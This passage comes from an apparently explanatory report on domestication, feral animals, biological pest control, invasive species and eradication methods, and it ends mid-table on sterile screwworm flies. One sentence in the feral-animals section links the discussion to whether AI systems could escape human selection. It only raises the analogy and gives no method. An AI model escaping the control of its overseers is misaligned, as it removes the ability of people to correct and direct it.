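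More recent work has kept the question open. *Tracking domestication signals across populations of North American raccoons* (Apostolov, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) reports that urban raccoons have shorter snouts than rural ones, as domestication syndrome would predict, although nobody has selectively bred them.

Lord and colleagues are right that the foxes do not establish a standard package of traits. Their third criterion is harder to use against the syndrome, because they found no data on individual animals for most of the fox traits, and missing data cannot show that a link is absent. Neither side disputes that selecting for behaviour also changed other traits. The selected foxes had lower stress hormone levels and a longer period for forming bonds, and Lord and colleagues suggest that the longer breeding season may follow directly from reduced fear.

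Side effects can be worse when breeders select for appearance. The Prince Edward Island farmers found that crossing two white-marked foxes sometimes produced young that held their heads askew, and Belyaev later saw the same defect in his own population.

Dogs are the best-known cases. Breeders of pugs and bulldogs favoured flat faces, and many of these dogs struggle to breathe because the soft tissue of the nose and throat has not shrunk along with the skull. Bulldog pups also have heads that are large relative to their mothers' narrow hips. In a survey of British breeders, Katy Evans and Vicki Adams (2010) found that vets had delivered 86 per cent of bulldog litters by caesarean section. Selecting for appearance was enough to cause these problems, even if no breeder wanted them.

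Purebred Dalmatians had a less visible problem, two faulty copies of a gene that helps the body process uric acid, which made them prone to bladder stones. Breeders may have spread the fault by selecting for well-defined spots. In 1973 the geneticist Robert Schaible crossed a Dalmatian with a pointer to bring back the working gene. After several generations of breeding back to Dalmatians, the descendants looked like the breed, but the American Kennel Club did not fully accept them until 2011.

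### How safe is a domestic animal?

Dogs still injure many people after thousands of years of domestication. A commonly cited estimate for the United States, based on a telephone survey from the early 2000s, is 4.5 million bites a year, of which about a fifth needed medical attention. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention counted 468 deaths from dog attacks between 2011 and 2021, or about 43 a year. The risk that any one dog kills someone is very small, but it adds up because the country has some 80 million pet dogs, or roughly two million for each death a year.

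Rabies kills far more people. *Estimating the Global Burden of Endemic Canine Rabies* (Katie Hampson and colleagues, 2015) puts the toll from dog-transmitted rabies at about 59,000 deaths a year, mostly in Asia and Africa, with a plausible range from 25,000 to 159,000. Breeding dogs for a gentle temperament gives little protection, because it doesn't control which diseases they carry, and the rabies virus can make a friendly dog aggressive. North America and western Europe eliminated this form of rabies by vaccinating dogs and controlling strays.

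Domestication does not rule out aggression, and some breeders of fighting dogs and guard dogs selected for it. The aggressive foxes show how far such selection can go, but the evidence from dogs is less dramatic. Deborah Duffy and colleagues surveyed owners for *Breed differences in canine aggression* (2008) and found that more than 20 per cent of Akitas, Jack Russell terriers and pit bull terriers had shown serious aggression towards unfamiliar dogs. However, dachshunds and Chihuahuas were among the breeds most aggressive towards people. Owners' reports are imperfect, and the ranking doesn't measure danger, because a pit bull's bite does much more damage than a Chihuahua's.

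A larger study, *Ancestry-inclusive dog genomics challenges popular breed stereotypes* (2022) by Kathleen Morrill and colleagues, found that breed explained only about 9 per cent of the behavioural differences between individual dogs. This is compatible with the fox results because the fox researchers selected on behaviour alone, whereas the people who created modern dog breeds over the past two centuries often cared most about looks. A breed's original purpose may therefore be a poor guide to a particular dog's behaviour, especially if breeders stopped selecting for that purpose long ago.

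### When human control ends

The fox experiment cannot show what happens to tameness once selection stops. Several tame foxes escaped from the farm for days, but all came back, and Trut thought they probably could not have survived in the wild. Other domestic animals have formed feral populations, which are relevant to whether AI systems could also escape human selection.

Feral populations can lose their tameness in a single generation, without any genetic change. Kittens that people handle between about two and seven weeks of age usually grow up friendly, while those that meet no people in that period tend to fear them for life. A stray cat's kittens can therefore behave like wild animals even though they are genetically much like their mother, but people who catch them early enough can often turn them into pets. In cats, as in the foxes, breeding mainly makes it easy for the animal to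 bond with people if it gets the chance.

Lord and colleagues note that, over more generations, feral animals of some species return to the breeding seasons of their wild ancestors. Pigs may need little genetic change to do this, because even farm pigs are less fertile outside the ancestral season, and wild boar can breed all year when food is plentiful. Feral pigs do very well without people. The US Department of Agriculture estimates that more than six million live in the United States, where they root up crops and can spread disease to farm herds.

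Feral dogs are often much less successful. Luigi Boitani and Paolo Ciucci, in *Comparative social ecology of feral dogs and wolves* (1995), describe a group in the mountains of central Italy in which only about one pup in twenty survived its first year. The group lasted because strays from nearby villages joined it. Dingoes are an exception. They descend from dogs that people brought to Australia more than 3,000 years ago and have maintained themselves in the wild ever since.

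Some horses may have been feral for even longer. Lord, Larson and Karlsson cite genetic work that identifies Przewalski's horse of central Asia as a feral descendant of the earliest domestic horses, those of Botai. Biologists had long regarded it as the last truly wild horse. Archaeologists dispute whether the people of Botai domesticated their herds, but if they did, about 5,000 years were enough for the descendants to pass as wild animals.

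Domestic ancestry does not make feral animals harmless to other species either. In *The impact of free-ranging domestic cats on wildlife of the United States*, Scott Loss and colleagues (2013) estimated that US cats kill 1.3 to 4.0 billion birds a year, and that ownerless cats cause most of these deaths. The range is wide because little is known about how many ownerless cats there are. People valued cats for hunting and had little reason to breed that behaviour out, so cats that live without owners still hunt.

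### Africanized honeybees

In 1956 the Brazilian geneticist Warwick Kerr imported queens of an African subspecies of honeybee. European bees produced little honey in the Brazilian tropics, and he hoped to breed a line with the vigour of the African bees and the gentleness of the European ones. He kept the colonies near Rio Claro behind grids that let workers through but not the larger queens. In 1957 a visiting beekeeper removed the grids, and 26 colonies swarmed into the countryside.

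The African bees survived and mated with the European bees already there. A honeybee queen mates in flight with a dozen or more males that may come from any colony in the area, so beekeepers could not stop the mixing by managing their own hives. The African bees also bred faster in the tropics and swarmed more often. Their descendants kept mostly African ancestry as they spread, and reached Texas in 1990.

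These Africanized bees have venom much like that of European bees, but they respond to a disturbance faster, in greater numbers and over a longer distance. By commonly cited estimates, they have killed more than a thousand people. Kerr had meant to breed out their defensiveness, but the bees escaped before he could. Outside the apiary, that defensiveness may have helped them against predators and honey hunters.

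Brazilian beekeepers eventually learned to manage Africanized bees with better protective clothing and hives further from houses, and many came to prefer them because they produce well and resist parasites. The bees reached Puerto Rico in the 1990s, and within about two decades the island's population had become nearly as gentle as European bees while keeping much of its African ancestry. In *A soft selective sweep during rapid evolution of gentle behaviour in an Africanized honeybee* (2017), Arian Avalos and colleagues found genetic signs of recent selection. One likely cause is that people on the crowded island destroyed the most aggressive colonies, which would have favoured gentler bees even though nobody controlled their mating.

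## How often have species released to control pests done what was intended?

In biological control, people use one living species to suppress another that is a pest, often releasing it in the hope that it will spread. Classical biological control uses a natural enemy from abroad, usually from the pest's native region. If the introduced species establishes itself, it finds the pest without help and may suppress it for decades at almost no cost, but it is also very hard to remove.

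People have released species to control pests thousands of times and recorded many of the failures, so the success rate is easier to estimate than it was for domestication. The most famous release shows in detail how one went wrong, but it is poor evidence of the overall rate.

### The cane toad in Queensland

Queensland farmers began growing sugar cane commercially in the 1860s. By the 1880s they had a serious problem with white grubs, the larvae of up to 13 species of native beetle, which eat the roots and kill the plants. According to *How did the cane toad arrive in Australia*, from the Australian pest animal website PestSmart, entomologists at the state's Bureau of Sugar Experiment Stations spent about 25 years trying insecticides, soil fumigants, parasitic fungi and native insects. These methods failed, cost too much or were hard to obtain.

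In 1932 Raquel Dexter presented a paper on cane toads to a congress of sugar cane scientists in Puerto Rico, where growers had imported the toads to eat similar beetles. She had examined the stomachs of 300 toads from 18 places. The entomologist Cyril Pemberton attended and promptly shipped 154 toads to Hawaii, according to the State Library of Queensland. Arthur Bell of the Queensland bureau was also there. Two years later Science News carried the story under the headline *Giant Toad Kills Grubs; Saves Puerto Rican Sugar* (1934).

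The toads may have helped in Puerto Rico, but stomach contents can show only that toads eat beetles, not that this made beetles scarce. Queensland's beetles were also different species with different habits.

In June 1935 the bureau's Reginald Mungomery caught 102 toads in Hawaii, and 101 survived the journey. They bred in an enclosure near Gordonvale, and on 19 August, eight weeks after they arrived, the bureau released 2,400 toads in the area. The bureau had not established whether the toads would eat the cane beetles, according to the National Museum of Australia's *Introduction of cane toads*.

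Walter Froggatt, the retired chief entomologist of New South Wales, warned that the toad might become "as great a pest as the rabbit or cactus". After he lobbied the federal government, the Director-General of Health banned further releases in December 1935. The bureau and the growers then lobbied the Queensland government, which pressed the prime minister to lift the ban. He did so in September 1936.

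Froggatt had little support from other scientists. The Conversation's *Everyone agreed cane toads would be a winner for Australia* reports that some called his views "decidedly pessimistic" and accused him of bias. The national science council had endorsed the toad, and the release met the quarantine rules. Those rules mainly concerned human health, so a species could pass without anyone checking its effects on native animals.

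Cane toads were poorly suited to controlling the beetles because they hunt on the ground, while the grubs live in the soil and the adults fly up to feed on leaves. Nobody evaluated the toads' effect on the crop for 85 years. In *A famous failure*, Shine, Ward-Fear and Brown (2020) found that sugar production did not rise significantly after the releases. They suggest that the toads may even have helped the beetles by eating the ants and poisoning the monitor lizards that preyed on beetles. Rodents that damage cane can eat toads safely, and may also have become more common. These explanations are tentative, but they would account for why the toads ate some beetles without increasing sugar production.

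### A faster front

The toads were far more successful at spreading than at controlling beetles. *Choose your meals carefully*, a study of how Australian lizards respond to toads, puts the toads' range in Australia at over 1.2 million square kilometres. Downie (2023), a zoologist writing for the amphibian charity Froglife, reports that toad densities in their native range are only 1 to 2 per cent of those in Australia.

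The cane toads' range in Australia at first grew by about 10 kilometres a year, but Australian Geographic's *Defining Moments in Australian History* puts their westward advance at 40 to 60 kilometres a year. Open country and warm weather probably helped, but the toads also changed. Toads in Hawaii, where the Australian toads' ancestors came from, are still fairly sedentary, according to *Locomotor performance of cane toads differs between native-range and invasive populations*, while toads at Australia's western front disperse much faster than those further back. *The thermal dependency of locomotor performance evolves rapidly within an invasive species* notes that many differences between Australian populations also appear in young raised in captivity, which suggests that the differences are heritable.

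The process behind this is called spatial sorting. The toads that travel furthest in a year form the front, where they can mate only with each other. Their young inherit some of the tendency to travel, and the fastest of those form the next year's front. This works even if the faster toads do not survive better or leave more offspring, because distance alone determines which toads meet. Ordinary selection may add to it, since the first toads to arrive find plenty of food and few rivals.

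Many native predators had never encountered the toads' poison. Populations of the yellow-spotted monitor, a large lizard, fell by more than 90 per cent after toads arrived. *Choose your meals carefully* reports that the species survives but remains rare where there are toads. Lace monitors also decline when toads first arrive, but they are still common at many sites that toads colonised long ago. The toads are not known to have driven any native species extinct. Researchers did not publish a survey of the toads' impact on native fauna until 1975, 40 years after the release.

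### Attempts to control the toads

In the 20 years to 2011, governments in Australia spent more than A$17 million on research into reducing the toads' impact. *An Efficient Method for the Euthanasia of Cane Toads (Rhinella marina)*, which gives that figure, reports that the research had found no effective way to combat their spread or impact. Volunteers still collect toads by hand, but CNN's *This warty, toxic pest threatens entire ecosystems* puts the population at about 200 million and the size of a clutch at up to 30,000 eggs. The few adults that a team misses can therefore replace the ones it catches.

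Trapping cane toad tadpoles works better locally. The tadpoles find and eat newly laid eggs of their own species by following the toxins in them. Funnel traps baited with those toxins removed nearly all the toad tadpoles from natural waterbodies (Crossland, Haramura and colleagues, 2012, *Exploiting intraspecific competitive mechanisms to control invasive cane toads (Rhinella marina)*). Most native species avoid the bait. The difficulty is that northern Australia has so many waterbodies.

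Other researchers have tried to train the predators. The biologist Georgia Ward-Fear and her colleagues released small cane toads in the Kimberley region of Western Australia just before the main invasion arrived. A monitor lizard that eats a small toad becomes ill but survives, and it learns to avoid larger toads. *Cane toads teach other animals to avoid their poison* reports that monitor populations stayed stable or grew where the team released the toads, compared with declines of up to 94 per cent elsewhere.

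The most ambitious current plan is to stop the toads before they reach the Pilbara, a mining region further south. *Cane toads are hopping towards the Pilbara* (Dunlop, Phillips and Dempster, 2025) argues for a waterless zone. Toads need water every few days in the dry season, and where natural water is scarce they rely on cattle troughs and dams. In November 2026 the mining company Rio Tinto and its partners committed A$28 million over five years. Starting in 2027, workers will modify or contain 685 pieces of water infrastructure across 7,500 square kilometres (finanzen.at, *Rio Tinto backs $20 million effort to stop Pilbara cane toads*, 2026).

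UA.News' *Western Australia to create waterless barrier against cane toads* reports that the front was then about 100 kilometres from Broome, just north of the planned zone, and that construction will take two to five years. Toads may therefore arrive before the barrier is complete. Even if it works, it will protect only land the toads have not yet reached.

### The mongoose and the rosy wolfsnail

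Sugar growers had moved other predators around the world before the toad. In 1872 the planter William Bancroft Espeut brought nine small Indian mongooses to Jamaica to kill rats in his cane fields. He reported good results, and planters elsewhere in the Caribbean and in Hawaii then imported mongooses too.

Mongooses eat rats, but they hunt by day and rats are mostly active at night. Black rats can also escape into trees. The mongooses also ate ground-nesting birds, reptiles and poultry, and within about 20 years many Jamaicans regarded them as pests. In Puerto Rico, mongoose stomachs contained many lizards, which eat insects, so the planters may have exchanged some rat damage for insect damage.

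Despite this experience, people released about 30 mongooses on the Japanese island of Amami-Oshima in 1979 to control a venomous snake. The snake is active at night, when mongooses rarely hunt, and the mongooses preyed on the island's rare native rabbit instead.

Officials released the rosy wolfsnail, a predatory snail from the southeastern United States, in Hawaii in 1955 and in Tahiti in the 1970s to control the giant African snail, which eats crops. There is little good evidence that it did so, and giant African snail numbers have also fallen in places without the wolfsnail. The wolfsnail follows the slime trails of other snails, and it readily follows those of small native tree snails. The Society Islands, which include Tahiti, once had 61 species of native tree snail. *From 61 species to five*, a 2003 paper by Trevor Coote and Éric Loève, reported that five survived in the wild.

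### Two successes, one of which became a threat

In the 1880s an Australian insect called the cottony cushion scale was killing citrus trees in California. The US Department of Agriculture sent Albert Koebele to Australia to look for the scale's natural enemies, and he found a small ladybird, the vedalia beetle. L. E. Caltagirone and R. L. Doutt describe what followed in *The History of the Vedalia Beetle Importation to California* (1989). The first 129 beetles arrived in Los Angeles in the winter of 1888–89. Entomologists put them on an infested tree under a tent, and by June they had distributed more than 10,000 descendants to growers. The county's orange shipments rose from 700 to 2,000 railway carloads in a year.

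The beetle still controls the scale in California. The scale returned in some orchards in the 1940s, when growers began to use insecticides that killed the beetles, and declined after they changed their spraying. Koebele had chosen well but was probably also lucky, since nobody had tested the vedalia's diet before releasing it in 1888, and it eats little except this scale and its close relatives.

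Australia had its own success against prickly pear, a group of American cacti that had covered roughly 24 million hectares by the 1920s. A government board imported eggs of an Argentine moth, *Cactoblastis cactorum*, whose caterpillars eat the cactus from inside. The board tested the caterpillars on crop plants, then released the moth in 1926. Most of the dense stands had collapsed by the early 1930s. This success was still recent when the bureau proposed the cane toad, and The Conversation names it as one reason for the consensus.

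The moth did little harm in Australia because there are no native cacti there. When the prickly pear ran out, its caterpillars briefly fed on melons and tomatoes in some places. The Caribbean does have native cacti, and people released the moth there in the 1950s because they considered some of them weeds. It was found in Florida in 1989, having either spread there on its own or arrived through the plant trade, and it has since moved along the Gulf coast to Texas.

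*What Magnitude Are Observed Non-Target Impacts from Weed Biocontrol?* (Suckling and Sforza, 2014) rates the moth's effect on one very rare Florida cactus as potentially massive, the highest grade on its scale. Suckling and Sforza consider about 87 native cactus species in North America likely to be attacked, although it is too early to judge the damage to most of them. Mexico has particular reason to worry because it has many wild cactus species and grows prickly pear for food. On Nevis and St Kitts, however, researchers found no extinctions 50 years after the moth's release. Some researchers are now looking for an insect that would control the moth.

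The moth eats cacti in all these places. Whether it was a success or a threat in each country depended on which other plants grew there, so an agent's record abroad is useful only if someone also checks what is different at home.

### What happened in 6,158 introductions

The BIOCAT database lists insects that people introduced to control insect pests. It covers 6,158 introductions of 2,384 species in 148 countries, up to the end of 2010.

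| Result | Introductions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| No record of permanent establishment | 4,151 | 67.4% |
| Established, but without satisfactory control of the pest | 1,387 | 22.5% |
| Satisfactory control | 620 | 10.1% |

About two-thirds of the introductions left no recorded lasting population. Of the agents that established themselves, 31 per cent gave satisfactory control, which in the database means that farmers needed other measures only occasionally, only in small areas or not at all.

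The success rate is higher when counted by pest, because people often tried several agents against one pest, or the same agent in several countries, and only one of these attempts had to work. Kenis, Hurley and colleagues, in *Classical biological control of insect pests of trees*, report from the same records that introductions brought 172 of 588 target pests under control, or 29 per cent. The 620 successes involved only those 172 pests, so many were repeats. The vedalia beetle, for example, has controlled the same scale insect in dozens of countries. Someone estimating a new release's chance of success would need to decide whether it resembles a first attempt or a repeat.

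A newer analysis, Seehausen et al. (2021), calls the 10 per cent figure conservative because it includes many poorly designed programmes. The database also counts an introduction as unsuccessful if nobody reported the result. Other errors raise the figure, because researchers are more likely to publish successes than failures and some early reports of spectacular control did not hold up. It is hard to say which bias is larger.

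Practice has improved since the 1950s and 1960s, when practitioners released many species with little study and few worked. Both the establishment rate and the success rate then rose each decade until the 1990s, when more than half of introductions established a population. Kenis and colleagues also found that success was more common against pests of woody plants than against other pests.

Weed control has a better record. Suckling and Sforza cite an earlier estimate that 61 per cent of weed agents established themselves and 32 per cent controlled the weed. Results from New Zealand are less impressive but still better than for insect pests. About 36 per cent of weed agents there failed to establish themselves, and 24 per cent gave a clear benefit.

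### How often weed agents harmed other plants

A non-target effect is harm to a species other than the intended pest. Suckling and Sforza searched for every reported case among 512 species released against weeds up to May 2012. They graded each case from minimal (occasional feeding) to massive (rapid decline or loss of a species). They called an effect significant only if it reduced a plant population or its reproduction.

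Of 512 agents released to control weeds, 469, or 91.6 per cent, had no reported attacks on other plants. Another 33 had minimal effects on other plants and six had minor ones. Only four, or 0.8 per cent, had significant effects: the moth *Cactoblastis*, and three weevils that attack native thistles in North America. All four harmed close relatives of the weeds they were meant to control.

The two researchers add that only two of the four were deliberately introduced to the places where they did harm. This is a little generous to the practice, because they also rate as major the moth's effect on two cacti in Nevis and St Kitts, where people released it deliberately. The distinction still matters, because an agent approved in one country may later spread to neighbouring countries that had no say in the decision.

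### What separates the good releases from the bad

Diet explains the five cases better than anything else. The vedalia beetle and the cactus moth eat small groups of related species, whereas the toad, the mongoose and the wolfsnail eat a wide range of prey. A species with a narrow diet has to find the pest or starve, and its numbers fall when the pest becomes rare. One with a broad diet can stay abundant on other prey whether or not it controls the pest, so it can keep hunting a native species that is close to extinction.

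Vertebrates make risky control agents largely because most eat many kinds of food and can learn to use new ones. Many insects, by contrast, can complete their life cycle only on a few hosts. But invertebrates can also do harm, as the wolfsnail did. It probably did more permanent damage than the toad because its prey lived only on small islands.

Before a release, researchers can measure a candidate species' diet through host-range testing. They keep the candidate in quarantine and offer it other species, starting with close relatives of the target and moving to more distant ones. In a no-choice test, the animal must eat the test species or starve, which shows whether it can use that species at all. In a choice test, the target is also available, which shows which species the animal prefers. Researchers also check whether the young can develop to adulthood, because an insect that feeds on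 a plant but cannot breed on it is unlikely to build up a population there.

Suckling and Sforza found laboratory host-range tests reliable for agents released against weeds. Insects usually accepted a wider range of plants in the laboratory than they used in the field, and Suckling and Sforza found no significant evidence that agents had shifted to unrelated hosts after release. Before releasing the vedalia beetle in the Galápagos Islands in 2002, more than a century after its release in California, scientists spent years testing whether it would eat native insects.

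Tests before release protect only the species that people include and care about. Researchers tested the thistle seed weevil before its release in the United States in 1969 and showed that it was safe for crops. It later attacked native thistles, and at least one species declined locally. This was predictable, but the officials responsible gave native thistles little weight compared with the benefit to rangeland, so better science would not have prevented the damage unless they had also valued those thistles more.

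Official review has the same limit. The cane toad had official approval, and the federal health authority, the only body that intervened, gave way to political pressure within a year. Review has since become much more demanding. Hajek, Hurley and colleagues (2016) date serious scientific concern about effects on non-target species to 1983, and New Zealand's 1996 law led to assessments that weigh harm to native species against the benefits of a release. Suckling and Sforza believe neither the cactus moth nor the thistle seed weevil would get permission today.

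Stricter rules also have drawbacks. Testing takes years, and the number of introductions has fallen since the 1970s. Regulators may also reject agents that would have been safe, because insects often accept more hosts in a cage than in the field. The pest then continues to do damage, or farmers continue to spray it.

### Does anyone look for the harm?

The low rate of recorded harm could reflect a lack of monitoring. Suckling and Sforza acknowledge that most programmes never studied their agents' effects after release, but they argue that a serious decline in a plant population would probably have attracted attention anyway.

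That argument is reasonable for conspicuous plants in well-studied countries but much weaker for insects. In 1906 entomologists began releasing a European parasitic fly, *Compsilura concinnata*, in the United States against the gypsy moth and other pests. It was a poor choice by modern standards because it can attack well over a hundred species. Its effect on large native silk moths remained unclear for nearly a century, until George Boettner and colleagues placed caterpillars of one species in Massachusetts woods and published the results in 2000. The fly caused 81 per cent of the deaths in the first three larval stages. Since it took this long to measure the harm to moths that are large and popular with collectors, similar harm to a small brown moth could easily go unnoticed.

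If Suckling and Sforza missed nine out of every ten significant cases, the true number would be 40 of the 512 weed agents, or about 8 per cent. Biological control would then be much less safe than they claim, but harmful agents would still be well outnumbered by those that failed to establish or had no useful effect. There is less evidence for agents released against insect pests, because BIOCAT records whether an agent controlled its target but has no comparable count of harm to other species.

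### Is the cane toad typical?

In 2009, researchers planning to release modified mosquitoes against dengue fever in north Queensland asked residents for examples of biological pest control. *The Importance of Long-Term Social Research in Enabling Participation* reports that 62 per cent named the cane toad. People living near Gordonvale had good reason to remember the toad, but its result was far from typical. A species released to control a pest will most likely die out or make little difference.

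The cane toad did little to control the beetles, which is a common way for such releases to fail. It was unusual because it also thrived and poisoned other animals. It shows what can happen when people release a predator with a broad diet without testing it, relying on results from elsewhere. The earlier release of the mongoose had already shown the danger of releasing such a predator.

It is much less clear how often such predators cause serious harm, because neither count includes toads, mongooses or snails. The 0.8 per cent figure for weed agents therefore cannot show that the harm done by cane toads was a rare outcome. *Methods for invasive species control are transferable across invaded areas* says that people introduced cane toads to more than 40 countries, but most of the research on their impact comes from Australia.

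A low rate of harm can also be misleading if the harm is permanent. The tree snails that disappeared from the Society Islands survive, if at all, only in zoos and a few reintroduced populations.

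## Can an invasive species be contained or removed once it has spread?

The harm a released species does is permanent only if nobody can remove it. Species released to control pests are a small part of the problem. People have moved far more species as livestock, pets and garden plants, or by accident in cargo and ships' ballast water.

### From arrival to invasion

Ecologists divide an invasion into four stages:

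1. Transport: people carry a species beyond its native range.
2. Introduction: it gets into the new environment by release, escape or accident.
3. Establishment: it reproduces there without human help.
4. Spread: it moves beyond the places where it first arrived.

An alien species is one that people have moved outside its native range, and it counts as invasive only if it spreads and does harm. A border inspector may be able to stop an invasion by seizing one parcel, but once the species has spread, people may have to search a whole country for it.

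Years or decades can pass between a species' introduction and its spread. European settlers brought domestic rabbits to Australia in 1788 and many times afterwards, but the rabbit populations stayed local. In 1859 a landowner in Victoria, Thomas Austin, received 24 rabbits from England, some of them wild-caught, and within about half a century rabbits had overrun most of the southern part of the continent. Joel Alves and colleagues (2022) used genetic evidence to trace the invasion mainly to that one shipment. Rabbits had been fairly harmless for the previous seventy years, which did not predict the invasion, probably because the later animals were better suited to living wild.

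A species can also start to spread because its surroundings change, for instance when people remove a competitor or bring in an animal that disperses its seeds. Some species just need time. Schmidt and Drake (2011), in *Time since Introduction, Seed Mass, and Genome Size Predict Successful Invaders*, looked at 7,866 ornamental plants grown in Hawaii since 1840. Only 5.3 per cent had established wild populations, but the share was 31 per cent among the 815 species that had been there for more than 80 years, which implies about 2.4 per cent for the more recent arrivals. Age may not explain the whole difference, since earlier gardeners may have chosen hardier plants or planted them more widely. Even so, the newer plants' behaviour so far probably understates how many will eventually establish wild populations.

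### The tens rule

In 1996 the ecologists Mark Williamson and Alastair Fitter proposed a rough guide that became known as the tens rule. About one in ten introduced species establishes itself, and about one in ten of those becomes a pest, or roughly one in a hundred of all introduced species. By "one in ten" they meant anything between 5 and 20 per cent. They treated insects released to control weeds as an exception. Suckling and Sforza explain that these insects establish themselves more often partly because people release them deliberately and in large numbers.

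The global totals look consistent with the second step. In *Summary for policymakers of the thematic assessment of invasive alien species*, Roy, Pauchard and colleagues (2023) report more than 37,000 established alien species and evidence of harm for more than 3,500 of them, about 9.5 per cent. They wrote the summary for IPBES, the intergovernmental body that assesses research on biodiversity. The share with such evidence ranges from 6 per cent of established alien plants to 22 per cent of invertebrates.

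Direct tests have given the rule less support. Jeschke and Strayer (2005), in *Invasion success of vertebrates in Europe and North America*, followed the freshwater fish, mammals and birds that people had moved between the two continents. About half of the introduced species established themselves and about half of those spread, or about one in four overall. The study's last step was spread rather than harm, so the comparison is not exact, but that difference cannot explain a gap as large as the one between one in four and the rule's one in a hundred.

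Will Pfadenhauer and Bethany Bradley compiled records of more than 12,000 plant species in *Quantifying vulnerability to plant invasion across global ecosystems* (2024). In well-studied places, between 7.2 and 33.8 per cent of established species did harm. The share averaged 17 per cent by country and 25 per cent by continent, and was higher on islands and in the tropics. Their research centre, NE CASC, suggests a "twenties rule" worldwide in *Revisiting the “Tens Rule”* (2024), though the tens rule still fits the northeastern United States and nearby Canadian provinces, where the average is 11.1 per cent.

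These plant figures are much higher than the 6 per cent in the IPBES summary, probably because IPBES counted only species for which it found studies documenting harm. Roy and colleagues themselves expect their numbers to be too low. *Quantifying levels of biological invasion* describes the tens rule as partly an artefact of how long species have been present. Of 26,242 alien plant species in Australia, 2,739 were invasive, or about one in ten, but researchers expected another 5,907 to become weeds, which would raise the share to about one in three.

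### The damage so far

Invasive species have contributed to 60 per cent of recorded extinctions worldwide and were the only known cause of 16 per cent, according to Roy and colleagues. Ninety per cent of the extinctions in which they were a main cause happened on islands. The brown tree snake, for example, wiped out the Guam flycatcher, a bird that lived only on that island.

The same summary puts the cost in 2019 at more than 423 billion dollars and says that costs have quadrupled every decade since 1970. Management accounted for only 8 per cent of the 2019 figure, and damage for the rest. Cuthbert and Courchamp (2022) found that management spending was 25 times lower before an invasion than after it.

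*Using species ranges and macroeconomic data to fill the gap* (Soto, Courtois and colleagues, 2025) later estimated costs missing from the data. News reports at the time, such as eNCA's *Invasive species cost trillions in damages*, gave a total of more than 2.2 trillion dollars since 1960, 17 times the earlier estimate. After an *Author Correction* (2025) that October, the paper gives 784 billion dollars, about six times the recorded cost of 127 billion, with a range from 228 billion to 5 trillion.

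That is an average of about 12 billion dollars a year. It isn't directly comparable with the IPBES figure, because Soto and colleagues used only 162 species with highly reliable national cost records and averaged over 63 years, while IPBES estimated the cost of invasions in general for one recent year. Both totals are rough. A more useful result for control is that damage peaked about 46 years after a species arrived. A government that waits for the damage to justify the expense of control will often face a species that has had decades to spread.

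### The arithmetic of removal

Suppose a population multiplies by λ (lambda) each year if people leave it alone. If they remove a share *p* of it every year, the survivors are a share 1 − *p*, and next year's population is

λ(1 − *p*) × this year's population.

The population shrinks only if λ(1 − *p*) is less than 1, which means that

*p* > 1 − 1/λ

To shrink a population that doubles each year, people must remove more than half of it every year, or more than four fifths if it grows fivefold.

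Suppose an invasive population of 10,000 animals doubles every year. If trappers kill 40 per cent of the animals each year, they kill 4,000 in the first year, but the 6,000 survivors grow to 12,000 by the second. If they kill 60 per cent, the population falls by a fifth each year, and they need about 42 years to reach the last animal. Killing 90 per cent a year shortens this to six years. If they stop when ten animals remain, the population will be back above 10,000 a decade later.

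In real populations, λ changes with population size. When trappers thin out a crowded population, the survivors have more food and may breed faster, so a removal rate that worked at first can become too low. When very few animals are left, breeding may slow because they struggle to find mates, which helps the trappers.

The last animals in an invasive population are the most expensive to remove, because a day of searching costs as much when few animals are left as when there are many. If each day of hunting gives every goat on an island a 1 per cent chance of being shot, hunters can kill half of 10,000 goats in about 69 days, but the final goat will take 100 days on average. In practice it may take longer, since the survivors are often animals that have learned to hide or that live where hunters rarely go.

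Felipe Cruz and colleagues (2009) report that a campaign on Santiago Island in the Galápagos removed all the goats, more than 79,000, for about 6.1 million dollars, and that the last 1,000 cost 2 million. That is 2,000 dollars for each of those goats and roughly 50 for each of the others. Hunters found the remaining herds by tracking "Judas goats", which wore radio collars and sought out other goats. After the last kill, the team spent almost half a million dollars more on checking that no goats were left.

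### Islands and continents

Attempts to eradicate invasive vertebrates from islands usually succeed. In *The global contribution of invasive vertebrate eradication*, Spatz, Holmes and colleagues (2022) collected records of 1,550 attempts on 998 islands since 1872. They report a success rate of 88 per cent, which compares successes with operational failures and leaves out islands that the species later reinvaded.

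| Target | Successful | Failed | Success rate | Removed, then reinvaded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rats | 545 | 74 | 88% | 135 |
| Mice | 51 | 19 | 73% | 7 |
| Cats | 80 | 12 | 87% | 5 |
| Hoofed animals other than pigs (mostly goats) | 150 | 13 | 92% | 4 |
| Stoats, weasels, mink and mongooses | 49 | 2 | 96% | 7 |
| All vertebrates | 1,081 | 146 | 88% | 167 |

Leaving out reinvasions is reasonable when judging whether a method can kill every animal. To judge whether islands stayed clear, reinvasions should be counted as failures, which lowers the success rate to about 78 per cent for all vertebrates and 72 per cent for rats. Spatz and colleagues say that people under-report failures, although they expect this to have little effect on the overall rate.

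The islands are also mostly small, with a median area of about 10 hectares for those where people eradicated rats. All the successful rat eradications together covered about 950 square kilometres, and cane toads occupy more than a thousand times that area in Australia. The success rate was somewhat lower on inhabited islands, at 82 per cent. Residents there may object to poison and can bring rats back with their supplies. Conservationists choose islands where they think they can succeed, so their success rate isn't the chance of eradicating an invasion picked at random.

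Invasive species can be removed from larger islands with enough persistence. The mongooses on Amami-Oshima multiplied to perhaps 10,000. Trappers caught the last known mongoose in 2018, and the Japanese government declared the island free of mongooses in 2024, after six years without another.

On continents, when people clear an invasive animal from an area, others of its species can move in from just outside. Roy and colleagues say that some large-scale eradications have succeeded but that many would probably be infeasible. In the sea, which has few barriers, most attempts to eradicate or contain an invader have failed.

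People can contain an invasive species instead of eradicating it if they build a barrier in time. In 1901 Western Australia began building a fence more than 1,800 kilometres long to keep out rabbits from the east. Rabbits had got past the line before workers finished the fence in 1907, and the state built two more fences behind it. The fences protected some farmland but did not keep rabbits out of the west.

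### Sterile flies and the screwworm

The best-known success on a continental scale was against the New World screwworm, and it used a method that does not require finding the last individuals. The screwworm is a fly that lays its eggs in the open wounds of warm-blooded animals. The larvae hatch within hours, eat living flesh and can kill an untreated cow.

Edward Knipling, an entomologist at the US Department of Agriculture, realised that sterile males could be used against the fly, because females usually mate only once and a female that mates with a sterile male produces no young. Factories could rear millions of flies and sterilise them with radiation, and aircraft could release them.

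In a 1955 paper, Knipling modeled a region with a million wild females and a million wild males, where people release two million sterile males each generation. He assumed that sterile males compete equally with wild males for mates and that each female with a fertile mate leaves one daughter.

| Generation | Wild females | Sterile males per wild male | Females that mate with a sterile male |
|---|---|---|---|
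| 1 | 1,000,000 | 2 | 66.7% |
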